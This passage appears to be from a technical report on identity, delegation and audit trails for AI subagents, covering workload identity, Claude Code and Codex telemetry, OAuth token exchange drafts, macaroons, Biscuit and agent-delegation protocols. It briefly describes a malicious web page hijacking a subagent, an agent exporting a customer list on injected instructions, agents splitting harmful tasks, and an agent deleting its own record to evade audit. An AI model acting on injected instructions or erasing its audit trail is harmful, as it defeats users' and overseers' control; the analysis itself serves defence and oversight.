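The key in step 2 matters because many credentials are bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use. The draft rules out bearer tokens as agents' identity credentials. A thief who copied the subagent's credential from a log could not use it without the secret key, and a thief who had both could use them only until the credential expired. Agents that sign their own records should also use this key, never a long-lived shared one. The records will outlast the credential, so the operator has to keep the public key for anyone who needs to check a signature later.

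In the draft's sample record for step 3, "agent-42" gives "agent-sub-1" permission at 10:01 to send email until 10:30. The record has its own identifier, which later actions could cite as the source of their permission. But the sample token for agent-42 permits only writing to a calendar, and no sample shows where the permission to send email came from. The samples are illustrations, and the draft does say that a subagent receives reduced authority. An auditor who found this mismatch in a real log would have to work out whether a record was missing or the parent had passed on a permission it never had.

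The draft covers the end of a subagent less well. It lists terminations among the signals that an agent should emit, but none of its four record types is meant for them. The nearest type records changes in permission, such as expiry and revocation, but a subagent can keep running after its permission expires or stop long before. With a separate end record, an investigator could check that every known subagent stopped when the user cancelled the task. Any later request under the same identifier would be a warning sign.

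### What workload identity proves

Companies already issue short-lived credentials to software automatically. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard for identifying workloads, which are running pieces of software such as processes or services. SPIRE is software that implements SPIFFE. When a process requests an identity, SPIRE first verifies properties of the process, such as the machine it runs on. It then issues a signed document containing the process's identifier, which other services can check. The identifier belongs to a trust domain, a set of systems that rely on the same issuing authority. WIMSE is the IETF's work on workload identity.

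*AI Identity* evaluated ten standards, regulations and guidelines for use with agents and rated only one entry, WIMSE and SPIFFE combined, as production-ready. It adds that they establish identity but not permission. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat an agent as a special kind of workload. They suggest adding a label to its credential so that a service can distinguish an AI agent from a conventional program or a program that a person is operating.

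A workload credential shows which process made a request, but not whether the model inside is behaving as intended. If a malicious web page hijacks the price-search subagent, its requests will carry the same valid credential, so the credential won't alert the fare service to the hijacking. The log will still attribute the requests to the right instance, which is useful for investigating afterwards.

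If subagents run as copies of one service, the operator can give them all the same SPIFFE identifier. Only their keys then differ, so a log that stores just the identifier does not show which copy acted. If one process runs both the parent and the subagent, it has access to both secret keys. Separate identifiers would still help to trace an honest mistake, but an attacker who took over the process could sign as either agent. Separate keys are therefore good evidence of which agent acted only when the operator also isolates the subagent, for example in its own container.

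### One identity per subagent or one for the whole team

Suppose ten subagents all use their parent's identity and one floods the fare service with faulty requests. The service can block all ten or none, and its log won't show which one was at fault. Subagents that share a credential usually share its permissions too, so the price-search subagent could buy a ticket. Sharing the parent's identity does save the operator most of the work of managing separate ones, and it may be enough for subagents that only read public information.

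But separate identities multiply quickly. If an agent starts five subagents, each of those starts five, and each of those starts five more, the operator must identify 155 subagents. The team of 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem would need 999 identities besides the lead agent's.

Software can issue these identities automatically, but they become expensive if the operator stores them in metrics, which are running totals of things like cost and usage. A metrics database typically keeps a separate series for each combination of labels, so a new label for every subagent would make it grow without limit. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the telemetry documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, says that identifiers for single prompts go into event logs but never into metrics. An operator can likewise keep instance identifiers in logs and traces, and break down the metrics by type of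 agent.

Identifiers can also put users' privacy at risk. Flanagan worries that services could match identifiers to track a person's activities across services. An identifier that lasts for a single run reveals less than a permanent one, provided that outsiders cannot see its link to the parent.

Whether a subagent gets its own credential could depend on what it can do. It should have its own if it can spend money, send messages or delete files, or if it runs in another runtime. A subagent that only reads can use its parent's credential, as long as the operator's own log records a separate identifier for the subagent and the identifier of its parent.

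### What the papers on agent IDs specify

*IDs for AI Systems* proposes a two-part identifier, with one part for the system and one for the instance. It tentatively recommends attaching a description of the system and a database of incidents involving it, in addition to the links between parent and child instances.

In one of the paper's cases, a user has an agent make scam phone calls, and the agent starts subagents, which may have different deployers. The telephone company stores each subagent's ID with the record of its call. After victims complain, the police contact the deployers named in the IDs and follow the parent links to the first agent and its user. The paper acknowledges that the police might also find the user by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs may only save time.

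Under the paper's scheme, a saved session keeps its old ID when a user reopens it. If a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets a new ID with a link to the original. If a deployer's software combines several instances into a new one, the new instance has links to all of them. An agent can therefore have several parents, which is more than Mishra and Sharad's parent field can hold.

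These links depend on the deployer noticing that a new instance exists. It may miss one when a user copies text from one session into another by hand, or runs a program at home that merges the answers of two hosted agents. The scammer could also pick deployers that issue no IDs, though the paper suggests that the telephone company could then refuse to connect callers without an ID. The paper leaves to future work the practical details for agents that users run themselves.

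*Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that an agent could split a harmful task among subagents, and that an ID could link their activities to the original agent. It argues that OAuth tokens cannot do this because each token is specific to one service. That is true of a basic token, but an optional field, the actor claim, can name the agent acting for the user. The paper separately considers linking an agent to a legal person, which it calls identity binding. A trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

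The attributes that *IDs for AI Systems* recommends do not include what a parent authorized a subagent to do, or when the subagent ended. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* comes closer by proposing certificates that could list an agent's tools and the autonomy it may exercise, but each certificate describes a single agent, not a handover between two. The omission matters little in the scam case, because nobody had legitimate authority to pass on. In the flight case, a parent link would identify the user's agent as the price-search subagent's parent, but would not show whether the subagent had permission to buy anything.

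### What coding agents and agent toolkits record

Claude Code already records parent links when an operator turns on tracing. Each model request and tool call by a subagent includes the subagent's identifier and, unless the main session started the subagent directly, the parent's identifier. An investigator therefore has to read a blank parent field as "the main session", and cannot tell from that field alone whether a program lost the value. The investigator can check this against the structure of the trace, where a subagent's steps appear beneath the tool call that started it. According to Anthropic's guide to its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents on the same software, the full delegation chain appears as one trace.

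Tracing is still in beta, however, and no telemetry is exported to the operator by default. The event log, which operators can turn on separately, contains less than the trace. When a subagent finishes, the log records its type, running time, model and number of tool calls, but not its identifier. By default it also replaces most user-defined agent names with "custom". If three custom subagents finish within a minute, the log will contain three "custom" entries, distinguishable only by details such as running time. An investigator who has both exports can at least match individual tool calls, because each call has the same identifier in the log and the trace.

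The record of a subagent's end is also easy to lose. Claude Code sends traces and events in batches, every five seconds by default, and any unsent data is lost if the process is killed. If the collecting server is unreachable, the agent keeps working and by default reports no error. A missing end record may therefore mean that the subagent crashed or the network failed, so it doesn't show that the subagent is still running.

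Permission records have a similar gap. The event log shows whether a tool call was allowed and whether the decision came from the user or from a setting. If a developer using the interactive version approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the log records "config" as the source of the decision for later uses, and those events don't identify the rule or the approval behind it. The log contains both the approval and the later actions, but no delegation identifier connects them.

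Claude Code keeps more detail on the developer's machine. *Inside the subagent trace file*, a post on a personal blog, describes a separate file for each subagent and a companion file that records which tool call started the subagent. This identifies the parent more precisely than anything in the event log. But files on a developer's machine are easy to alter, and by default Claude Code deletes session transcripts and other application data after 30 days.

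Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gives each agent its own thread. OpenAI's *Subagents* defines a subagent as a delegated agent that Codex starts for a specific task, and users can open its thread to inspect the work. *Codex.Subagents*, the documentation for a third-party toolkit called Codex SDK, describes explicit links between parent and child threads and a function that lists a parent's children. A developer could call this function again on each thread it returns to list every recorded descendant, as Shavit and colleagues' shutdown proposal requires.

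Running a subagent in its own thread does not give it separate authority. According to OpenAI, a custom agent inherits several settings from the parent session unless its own definition changes them, including the sandbox mode, which limits what the agent can access. Unless a developer sets a tighter limit, the price-search subagent would have the same access as its parent.

According to OpenAI, a span in an Agents SDK trace can represent an agent run, a model call or a tool call, along with its relationships to other operations. OpenAI's Agents API builds its traces only after a turn ends, so an agent's answer can arrive before the trace. Developers can export those traces only if trace export is enabled for their organisation.

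### How a missing identity looks in a log

A log entry can look complete without identifying the agent that acted. Here are three invented entries for the airline ticket:

| Entry | What the airline cannot tell |
|---|---|
| 10:04, key "travel-prod", ticket bought | Which of the programs that share the key bought it |
| 10:04, agent "price-search", ticket bought | Which copy of the price-search agent bought it, and for which customer |
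| 10:04, user "A. Moreau", ticket bought | Whether the traveller or an agent bought it |

Shared keys seem to be common. *AI Identity* cites figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identity holders, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. It does not give the sample, question wording or sponsor, and the two figures may answer different questions, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is. They are consistent with the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata survey, in which most organisations could not trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. *AI Identity* also cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1, but these include accounts for ordinary software, so the ratio does not show how many agents there are.

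Many users can also share one credential. Anthropic's guide warns that when a company serves many users from one deployment, the telemetry identifies the company's credential, not the user the agent acted for. To tell users apart, the developer has to attach the user's identity to each request.

Reused names also cause confusion. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, advises developers to have each called agent log its work under its own unique name. This distinguishes a price-search agent from a booking agent, but to distinguish ten copies of the price-search agent, the developer also needs to add an instance identifier to the name or store one beside it.

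The entry under the traveller's name is perhaps the most misleading, because nothing about it looks wrong. Claude Code has no service account of its own, and its telemetry attributes commands and file edits to the developer who started the session, though it also shows that Claude Code was the program involved. An outside server that receives only the developer's usual password or key may have no sign that an agent was involved. If the subagent had its own account instead, the server would record the agent but not the person it was working for. The server therefore needs a credential that names both the agent and the person.

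## Passing authority through an authorisation server

Since 2020, OAuth has had a standard way to name both the agent and the person in one credential. OAuth defines four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, here the traveller. The client is the program that requests access, here the user's agent. The resource server is the service the client requests access to, such as the agency's booking system. The authorisation server checks who the traveller is, asks for their consent and issues a token that the resource server will accept.

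An agent in the middle of a chain has two of these roles. The agency's agent is a resource server when the user's agent calls it, and a client when it calls the airline. The token it received is for use at the agency, so the airline should refuse it. In a token exchange, the agency's agent sends this token to the authorisation server and gets back a new one for the airline. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones and colleagues, 2020), which the IETF published as the standard RFC 8693, defines the procedure. Support is still spreading. Cognito, Amazon's login service for developers, added token exchange only in November 2026, according to *Amazon Cognito Adds Token Exchange, So Agents Stop Forwarding User Tokens* (2026).

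### Impersonation and delegation

An exchange request contains a subject token, which represents the person the client is working for. It may also contain an actor token, which represents the party that will use the new token.

With impersonation, the new token names only the traveller, so the airline cannot tell the agent from the traveller. The authorisation server can still limit what the token permits and for how long. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows instructions on a web page and exports a customer list at 2 a.m. The customer database logs only the employee whose token the agent used.

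With delegation, the token identifies the traveller as its subject and the agent in the actor claim, "act". Ping Identity, which sells identity software, gives an example without AI in its documentation. A customer phones a call centre about a problem with their water supply. The operator exchanges two tokens, one for the customer and one for the operator, for a new token that permits booking a repair but not ending the customer's contract. The repair request then shows both people.

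Darinor reports that the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, recommended in October 2025 that agents stop impersonating users and act under delegated authority. RFC 8693 supports both methods and leaves the choice to the authorisation server. So an agent that sends both tokens may still receive a token that names only the traveller.

### The flight in two exchanges

Suppose that the agency and the airline both accept tokens from one authorisation server, and that the user's agent is TripHelper copy 7f3a. TripHelper sends the server the traveller's token as the subject token and its own as the actor token. It receives this token for use at the agency (real tokens give the expiry time as a number of seconds):

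```json
{
  "sub": "traveller",
  "act": { "sub": "triphelper-7f3a" },
  "aud": "agency",
  "scope": "flights:search flights:book",
  "exp": "10:15"
}
```

TripHelper sends the token to the agency's agent with the booking request. The agency's agent submits it to the server as the subject token, adds its own actor token and receives a token for the airline:

```json
{
  "sub": "traveller",
  "act": {
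    "sub": "agency-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "triphelper-7f3a" }
  },
  "aud": "airline",
  "scope": "flights:book",
  "exp": "10:10"
}
```

The current actor is on the outside, and earlier actors are nested inside it. The scope has narrowed to booking, and the token expires five minutes sooner. The airline can see from this token that the agency's agent is calling, that TripHelper came before it and that both are working for the traveller.

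Now suppose that the agency's agent asks for a token on the agency's own behalf. The chain is then flattened:

```json
{
  "sub": "agency-agent",
  "aud": "airline",
  "scope": "flights:book",
  "exp": "10:10"
}
```

The flattened token no longer names the traveller or TripHelper, but the sale goes through as before because the audience, scope and expiry time are the same. The token may even be accurate if the agency pays the airline from its own account, since the agency did authorise that payment. But the token now leads back only to the agency, so an investigator can trace the ticket to the traveller's grant only if the agency recorded which incoming token led to the purchase.

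A token can also lose its record of the agents. If the authorisation server uses impersonation at the second exchange, the token still names the traveller as the principal but names neither agent. Even a complete list of agents doesn't always show the number of hops, because RFC 8693 doesn't specify what to write when one agent exchanges tokens twice. One server may list that agent twice and another only once.

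### What the nested names are good for

Under RFC 8693, earlier actors are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions." The airline must base its decision on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. If the airline stops trusting TripHelper after a series of faulty bookings, it can see TripHelper in the second token, but under the standard it may not refuse the sale for that reason. Its only option would be to refuse the agency's agent, which would also turn away all of that agent's other customers.

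This rule applies to the service that receives a token, not the server that issues it, so the authorisation server can still refuse an exchange before the airline is involved. WorkOS's *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem* therefore goes too far when it concludes from the rule that OAuth does not enforce the delegation chain. The optional "may_act" claim helps by naming a party that is allowed to become the actor. If the token sent to the agency named only the agency's agent in this claim, the server could refuse to exchange it for anyone else.

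An auditor is free to use the nested names, but they don't show when each handover happened or what limits applied, because RFC 8693 keeps expiry times and audiences out of the actor claim. The standard also defines no delegation identifier, so two bookings by the same traveller through the same agents look alike.

Logging each token's identifier doesn't solve this by itself. Jones and colleagues state that an exchange creates no "tight linkage" between the old token and the new one, so the agency's log and the airline's log would contain different identifiers. Only the agency's agent and the authorisation server handle both tokens, so an auditor who doesn't want to rely on the agency needs the server's log of exchanges.

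### A signed record for each handover

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in the existing mechanisms. A service sees the final scope but cannot check whether an agent along the way widened it. Only the authorisation server writes the list of actors, so the delegating agent leaves no evidence of its own that it agreed to the handover. The mechanisms also have no procedure for pausing a handover to ask the user.

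Their draft adds a claim called "delegation_chain", which contains a record for each handover between agents, newest first. It is a top-level claim, so a service could presumably base decisions on it without breaking the rule about nested actors. TripHelper's handover to the agency would produce a record like this:

| Field | Status | Content in the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| delegator_id | Required | TripHelper copy 7f3a |
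| delegatee_id | Required | The agency's agent |
| delegation_timestamp | Required | 10:02 |
| scope | Optional | Search for and book flights |
| delegated_policy | Optional | A rule that software can check, such as "at most 400 euros" |
| operation_summary | Optional | "Book a cheap flight" |
| root_evidence_ref | Required for the first delegation if the system keeps structured evidence of consent | A reference to the traveller's original approval |
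| delegator_signature | Recommended | TripHelper's signature over the fields above |
| as_signature | Required | The authorisation server's signature over the same fields |

A service can use the two agent identifiers to look up the agents' public keys. If it requires both signatures, a compromised authorisation server cannot forge a handover without TripHelper's key, and TripHelper's operator cannot easily deny a real one. The record's closest equivalent to a delegation identifier is the reference to the original approval, which identifies what the traveller approved. The later grants have no identifiers of their own.

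The draft also has TripHelper ask the server for a token for the agency's agent, whereas RFC 8693 lets the agency's agent exchange a token that it has received. Before issuing the new token, the server checks that TripHelper's token is valid and allows delegation, that the requested scope is no wider than TripHelper's, and that the agency's agent is genuine and active. The server can also limit the length of the chain, with a recommended maximum of five hops.

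The policy field would matter most in the flight case. If it contained the 400-euro limit and the agency's agent tried to pass on authority without that limit, the server would have to refuse. But if TripHelper mentioned the limit only in its message to the agency, the ticket could still cost 1,900 euros even though every signature in the chain was valid.

An operator may also leave out the fields that close the gaps. The draft's minimal record has the two identifiers, the time, a summary and the server's signature, so it shows neither the limits nor the delegating agent's agreement. The draft still requires the airline to check that the scope never widened from one token to the next, but the airline holds only the last token and, without scopes in the records, has nothing to compare it with.

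### Problems in the first version

Some of the draft's rules and examples contradict each other. In a continuous chain, the agent that receives authority at one handover is the one that passes it on at the next. If TripHelper delegates to the agency's agent, which then delegates to the airline's agent, the agency's agent should be the recipient in the older record and the delegator in the newer one. The draft's formula instead compares the older record's delegator, TripHelper, with the newer record's recipient, the airline's agent. Software that followed the formula literally would reject the draft's own two-record example.

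That example also seems to break the rule that authority can only narrow. Agent A gives agent B a policy that allows only the action "cart_op". Agent B then gives agent C a policy that allows "inventory_check" for one item, which B's policy does not permit. A longer example in the appendix adds "inventory_op" to B's policy, but "inventory_check" would still fail a literal comparison because the names differ.

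These are probably mistakes in the examples, but they show how hard it is to compare policies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that for expressive policy languages, software may be unable to tell whether one policy is narrower than another. A service may then rely on the authorisation server's signature as evidence that the server checked, in which case the airline is again trusting the server alone.

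The draft is also unclear about where the chain starts. In the examples, the first record is the handover from agent A to agent B, but in another passage the user's grant to agent A is also a record. If the examples are right, the traveller's grant of 400 euros has no record in the chain, and a verifier has to find it through the reference to the original approval. The draft's list of parameters for a delegation request also lacks one for the delegating agent's signature.

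The appendix does contain a useful idea for finding where an instruction changed. Its sample token includes the text the user approved, "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart", and the time of the click. A separate note records that the system took this to cover inventory operations. In the flight case, a similar note could show how TripHelper turned "cheap" into a price limit, if TripHelper described its interpretation correctly.

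### Asking the user during the task

Liu and colleagues' draft lets the authorisation server pause a handover and ask the user to approve it. They recommend this for agents that are new to the user, for high-risk operations such as payments, and for handovers to another company without a prior agreement. TripHelper would open a page showing the agency's agent, the scope and policy, and a summary of the task. Once the traveller approved, TripHelper would repeat its request. A traveller who noticed that the price limit was missing could refuse.

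*OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes an early draft that places the check at the other end of the chain. The airline would first reject the order and return a signed description of the ticket. The agents would relay this description to the authorisation server, which would ask the traveller or another suitable person for approval. The server would then issue a token for exactly that purchase, and the airline would check that the repeated order matched it. The agency's agent couldn't misdescribe the ticket as a cheap economy seat, because changing the description would invalidate the airline's signature.

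The check at the airline would catch a mistake made anywhere earlier in the chain, since the traveller would see the actual fare of 1,900 euros. But if the airline never received the 400-euro limit, it would not know when to ask the traveller, so it would have to ask about every purchase by an agent or choose its own threshold.

### Tokens inside one company and between two

Other OAuth work concerns how to pass the user's identity along with a request. *Transaction Tokens*, by Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), describes short-lived tokens for use within one trusted domain, such as a company's internal systems. At the agency, a booking might pass through a fare search, a customer database and a payment service. Each would be able to read from the transaction token who started the booking and for what purpose. *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, by Raut (2026), proposes recording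 the agent in the actor claim and the principal in the existing subject field.

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes identity chaining, a procedure for passing authority from one company to another when each has its own authorisation server. In the flight case, the agency's agent would ask the agency's server for a short-lived grant addressed to the airline's server. The agent would then present the grant to the airline's server and receive a token for the airline. The airline's server must already trust the agency server's signing key.

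DeCock, who works for a company that sells authorisation software, writes that the second company then knows who authorised the request and what they were allowed to do. That depends on what the servers pass on, because both may add, change or remove claims. The specification gives practical reasons for allowing these changes. One person may be "johndoe@a.example" at one company and "doe.john@b.example" at the other, and a bank may want to pass on a customer's transaction limit but not their account type. The specification doesn't define a format for the claims passed between the servers, and it treats information about services called earlier as optional. An auditor could therefore find the traveller under different names at the agency and the airline, with no agents listed at either.

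Liu and colleagues' draft would require the airline's server to keep the delegation chain, but it is inconsistent about signatures. In one passage, services must check each record with the key of the server that issued it, while in another the receiving server signs the earlier records again. After re-signing, the airline's systems could check only the airline server's signature, and an outside auditor would have to rely on that server's record of what the agency had sent.

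DeCock also describes a proposal to combine transaction tokens with identity chaining. The internal token would never leave the agency, whose server would remove internal details before issuing a grant for the airline. This would protect the agency's business information, but the airline could no longer see which of the agency's subagents took part.

### Proposals to make the actor list verifiable

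*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the actor list across exchanges. The paper defines six profiles, which are sets of rules for different needs. According to WorkOS, one profile keeps the whole chain readable, while another lets each hop prove that it was authorised without exposing the rest of the chain. The second would suit an agency that doesn't want the airline to know its other suppliers.

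McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) tries to make different kinds of token represent actors in the same way. A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), points out that a visible list of actors is independent evidence only if someone has separately signed the earlier hops. Another companion draft, on actor proofs, has each new actor sign its own participation and, unlike Liu and colleagues' draft, defines a request parameter for sending the proof.

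The actor proofs and Liu and colleagues' records would settle different disputes. Under the actor-proof draft, the agency's agent signs when it joins the chain, so the agency could not easily deny having taken part. Under Liu and colleagues' draft, TripHelper signs when it hands over the task, which is better evidence of what authority it passed on. Both signatures would help settle a dispute over the lost 400-euro limit.

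Most of these proposals are far from being standards:

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | Token exchange and the actor claim | Standard since January 2020 |
| Identity chaining | Requests between companies | Approved; awaiting publication on 21 August 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Requests within one trusted domain | Working group draft; version 08 dated March 2026 |
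| Transaction tokens for agents | Agents and principals in transaction tokens | Individual draft; May version expired on 23 November 2026 |
| Delegation chain | Limits and signatures at each hop | Individual draft; June version expires on 8 December 2026 |
| Actor chains | Preserving and checking the list of actors | Individual draft; June version expires on 17 December 2026 |
| Actor profile | Consistent use of the actor claim | Individual draft; April version expired on 1 November 2026 |

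Drafts routinely expire at the IETF, where each one lapses after six months unless its authors update it. Identity chaining is the furthest along of the newer documents. Its IETF approval record mentions many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source identity server.

The number of competing drafts is an obstacle. According to the IETF (2026) minutes of a June 2026 meeting, George Fletcher, a co-author of the transaction tokens draft, said he was tracking more than 70 links on agents and delegation and complained that there was "too much for one person to read". Flanagan (2026) warns in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussion in the OAuth working group does not mean acceptance as a standard. A developer who builds on one of the individual drafts now may have to replace it later.

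### The price of asking the server every time

If every handover goes through an authorisation server, one party can refuse to widen authority, log all exchanges and stop issuing tokens when the principal cancels a task. Without such a server, an investigator would have to reconstruct the delegation chain from each agent operator's records.

Under RFC 8693, revoking the traveller's token to cancel a task does not automatically revoke the tokens obtained from it, although a product may add this. Liu and colleagues would make every token derived from a revoked grant invalid. The airline would still need to learn of the revocation, either by querying the server or by receiving notices. Otherwise it will accept the token until it expires, and the draft recommends a lifetime of 5 to 15 minutes. That limits the damage from a long task that has gone wrong, but it may not stop a ticket purchase,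 which takes only seconds.

Short token lifetimes also mean more requests. If each of the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had renewed a single token every 15 minutes, the run would have needed about 115,000 tokens, an average of about one request per second. Renewing every 5 minutes would have required about 344,000 tokens, or about three requests per second. Availability is likely to be a bigger problem than the number of requests because, as WorkOS notes, the whole workflow fails if the authorisation server goes down.

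Recording more about each hop also makes the token larger. Liu and colleagues estimate that each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes. A chain of five hops would add 2.5 to 5 kilobytes, and proxies commonly limit request headers to 8 kilobytes. The server could store the chain and put only a reference in the token, but the airline would then have to make another request to read the chain.

The dependence on trust is harder to remove. An attacker who controls an authorisation server could issue tokens with a false list of actors, and a service could not detect this independently unless the agents had signed the handovers themselves. Servers at different companies also need to trust each other's keys in advance. If 100 companies arranged this in pairs, they would need up to 4,950 agreements, though a shared trust framework could reduce the number.

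An agency and an airline with a long-standing contract can set this up once. An agent that finds another in an online directory may share no authorisation server with it and have no time to arrange one before the task is due. For such cases, some researchers propose tokens that an agent can narrow and pass on without contacting a server.

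## Passing authority with tokens that agents extend themselves

A capability token gives whoever presents it permission to do something specific, such as booking a flight. Some formats let the holder attenuate the token, which means adding a restriction, and pass it on without contacting the issuer or any other server. The holder has to bind the restriction cryptographically to what the token already contains so that the recipient can't remove it.

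### A price limit that the agency cannot remove

The best-known method comes from *Macaroons* (2014), by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues. A macaroon is a token whose signature each holder can extend. The signature uses HMAC, which computes a hash from a message and a secret key. Someone without the key can't compute the correct hash or work out the key from a hash.

Suppose the traveller has an account with the airline, and at 10:00 the airline issues a macaroon for booking any flight on that account. The traveller's phone adds the restriction "economy only" and passes the macaroon to TripHelper. TripHelper adds a price limit and a deadline of 11:00, then passes it to the agency's agent. The signatures build on one another:

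```
S0 = HMAC(airline's secret key, token identifier)
S1 = HMAC(S0, "class = economy")
S2 = HMAC(S1, "price <= 400 EUR")
S3 = HMAC(S2, "time < 11:00")
```

Each signature is the key for the next one, and the holder deletes the old signature before passing the macaroon on. The agency's agent therefore receives the identifier, the three restrictions and S3, but not S0, S1 or S2.

When the agent places an order, the airline starts from its secret key, recomputes all four signatures and compares the last one with S3. If they match, it checks the order against every restriction. The business-class ticket for 1,900 euros fails on both class and price. To remove the price limit, the agency's agent would have to compute a new final signature from S1, which it never received. Adding "price <= 2000 EUR" wouldn't help, because the airline would still enforce the 400-euro limit.

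The airline can see which limits apply, but not who added them. TripHelper could put its name in a restriction, but anyone else who held the macaroon could add TripHelper's name too. The macaroon also doesn't stop the agency from buying two tickets at 390 euros each, although the traveller authorised only one flight. To prevent that, the airline would have to record that the macaroon had already been used.

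Another kind of restriction, the third-party caveat, can help with the missing record. It requires fresh proof from another service before the macaroon works. TripHelper could require proof that an audit service had recorded the order, and the airline would then refuse any order without that proof. This adds an extra request to the audit service.

Verifying the macaroon requires the secret key, so only the airline can do it. The agency has to trust that the macaroon is valid until it places the order, and if the airline shared the key, the agency could forge macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues concede that macaroons' only real advantages over older public-key systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. Madden (2024) shows in a set of slides that macaroons can carry standard OAuth fields such as scope and expiry as restrictions, but gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

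### Tokens that anyone can check

Biscuit, a later format, replaces the shared secret with public keys. Its creator explained on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that the change was made because verifiers needed the secret. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) introduces Biscuit alongside the two formats it is modeled on, the macaroon and the JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed format that many OAuth tokens use.

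A Biscuit token consists of blocks. The issuer signs the first block with its secret key and includes in it the public half of a new key pair. The holder receives the secret half. To add a restriction, the holder signs a new block with the secret half it received, includes the public half of another new pair, and passes on the new secret key instead of the old one. A recipient can narrow the token further but can't remove the restrictions already in it. Anyone who has the issuer's public key can verify the whole token, so the agency could check it before searching for fares.

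Biscuit's restrictions are small logical rules, which can express more than a list of permitted actions. But the throwaway keys aren't tied to anyone's identity, so an ordinary block, like a macaroon's restriction, doesn't identify who added it.

User Controlled Authorization Networks (UCAN) addresses this. Each handover produces a new signed token that contains the earlier ones, and the parties identify themselves with decentralised identifiers, a W3C standard for identifiers that need no central registry. An airline could therefore see TripHelper's signature on the handover to the agency. Two designers of competing protocols have criticised UCAN. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, objects that the nested tokens grow with the square of the chain's length and that UCAN's permissions are too simple to express a budget. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, objects to the infrastructure that the identifiers require.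 This second objection is weaker where the identifier is itself a public key, because nobody has to look the key up.

### Four proposals for agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests "delegation capability tokens" based on macaroons or Biscuit. In its example, an agent wraps its credentials for a Google Drive server in a token that permits only reading, and only from one project folder, and gives a subagent that token instead of the raw credentials. Each later agent could add further restrictions. The paper also suggests controlling which permissions an agent may grant to others separately from those it may use. It offers the tokens as an illustration and doesn't specify a format, who holds the keys or how to identify the person at the start of the delegation chain.

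Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) records authority but doesn't enforce it. The issuer, such as the app where a person approves a task, signs a record of the person's identifier, the permitted tools and a free-text statement of what the person wanted. Each delegation adds an agent's identifier, the time and a summary of the intended action. Nobody can change the limits as the task is passed on, so TripHelper could not narrow "any flight" to "economy" without a new token.

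In version 0.1, the issuer's key signs every hop. Dalugoda acknowledges that a signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded the hop, not that the agent made it, and plans separate keys for version 0.2. The shared key also undermines offline use, the protocol's main attraction. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can verify a chain without a network, but to extend the chain, an agent must either contact the issuer or hold the issuer's secret key, which would let it invent hops for other agents.

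The last hop in an HDP chain is also unprotected because no later signature covers it. Dalugoda writes that verification fails if someone removes any hop, but this is true only of earlier hops, which every later signature covers. The agency's agent could delete its own entry and send the airline a shorter chain that passes all seven of the protocol's checks. Macaroons and Biscuit prevent this because each holder withholds the key that the recipient would need to restore an earlier version.

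Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit and adds the names that Biscuit lacks. The first block contains the root identity, the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each delegation adds a block that names the delegator and the recipient, sets narrower limits and gives a reason for the handover. When the work is finished, the last agent can add a block with the work's cost and a hash of the result. A short-lived subagent is identified by its public key, but the parent generates the key pair and so could also sign as the subagent.

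According to the paper, each agent signs its block with its own key. In the worked example, however, the tool's server fetches only the root's public key before verifying the signatures. If it checks nothing else and the blocks use Biscuit's throwaway keys, the server can confirm that someone who held the token added a block, but not that the named delegator did. To confirm that, it would have to check each agent's signature against that agent's published key.

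The spending ceiling applies to each token separately. TripHelper could give two agencies each a token with a 400-euro ceiling, and both could buy a ticket. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), a design for US federal agencies, returns to a central service that checks each proposed handover and issues a token. The token contains the sender, recipient, permitted actions, stated purpose, applicable policies and a hash of the parent token. The service signs tokens with HMAC, so nobody else can verify them without its secret key. Because agents cannot extend tokens themselves, the design resembles an OAuth authorisation server more than a macaroon, but it records each hop in much more detail than OAuth's list of actors.

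| Proposal | What a hop adds | Who holds the signing keys | What a recipient can verify offline | The human principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation capability tokens | Restrictions | Not specified | The chain if built on Biscuit; nothing if built on macaroons, unless the recipient is the target service | Not specified |
| HDP 0.1 | Agent, time and summary of the action | The issuer, for every hop | That the issuer signed the grant and the hops shown, and that the token is current | Named by the issuer, with an optional proof-of-humanity credential |
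| AIP, in its form for chains | Delegator, recipient, narrower limits and reason | The root, and each agent for its own block | Signatures, limits and expiry, once it has the public keys | May be missing; the root key can belong to a company's system |
| SentinelAgent | Sender, recipient, permissions, purpose, policies and a link to the parent token | The central service | Nothing | Named in the first token; a separate login has to authenticate them |

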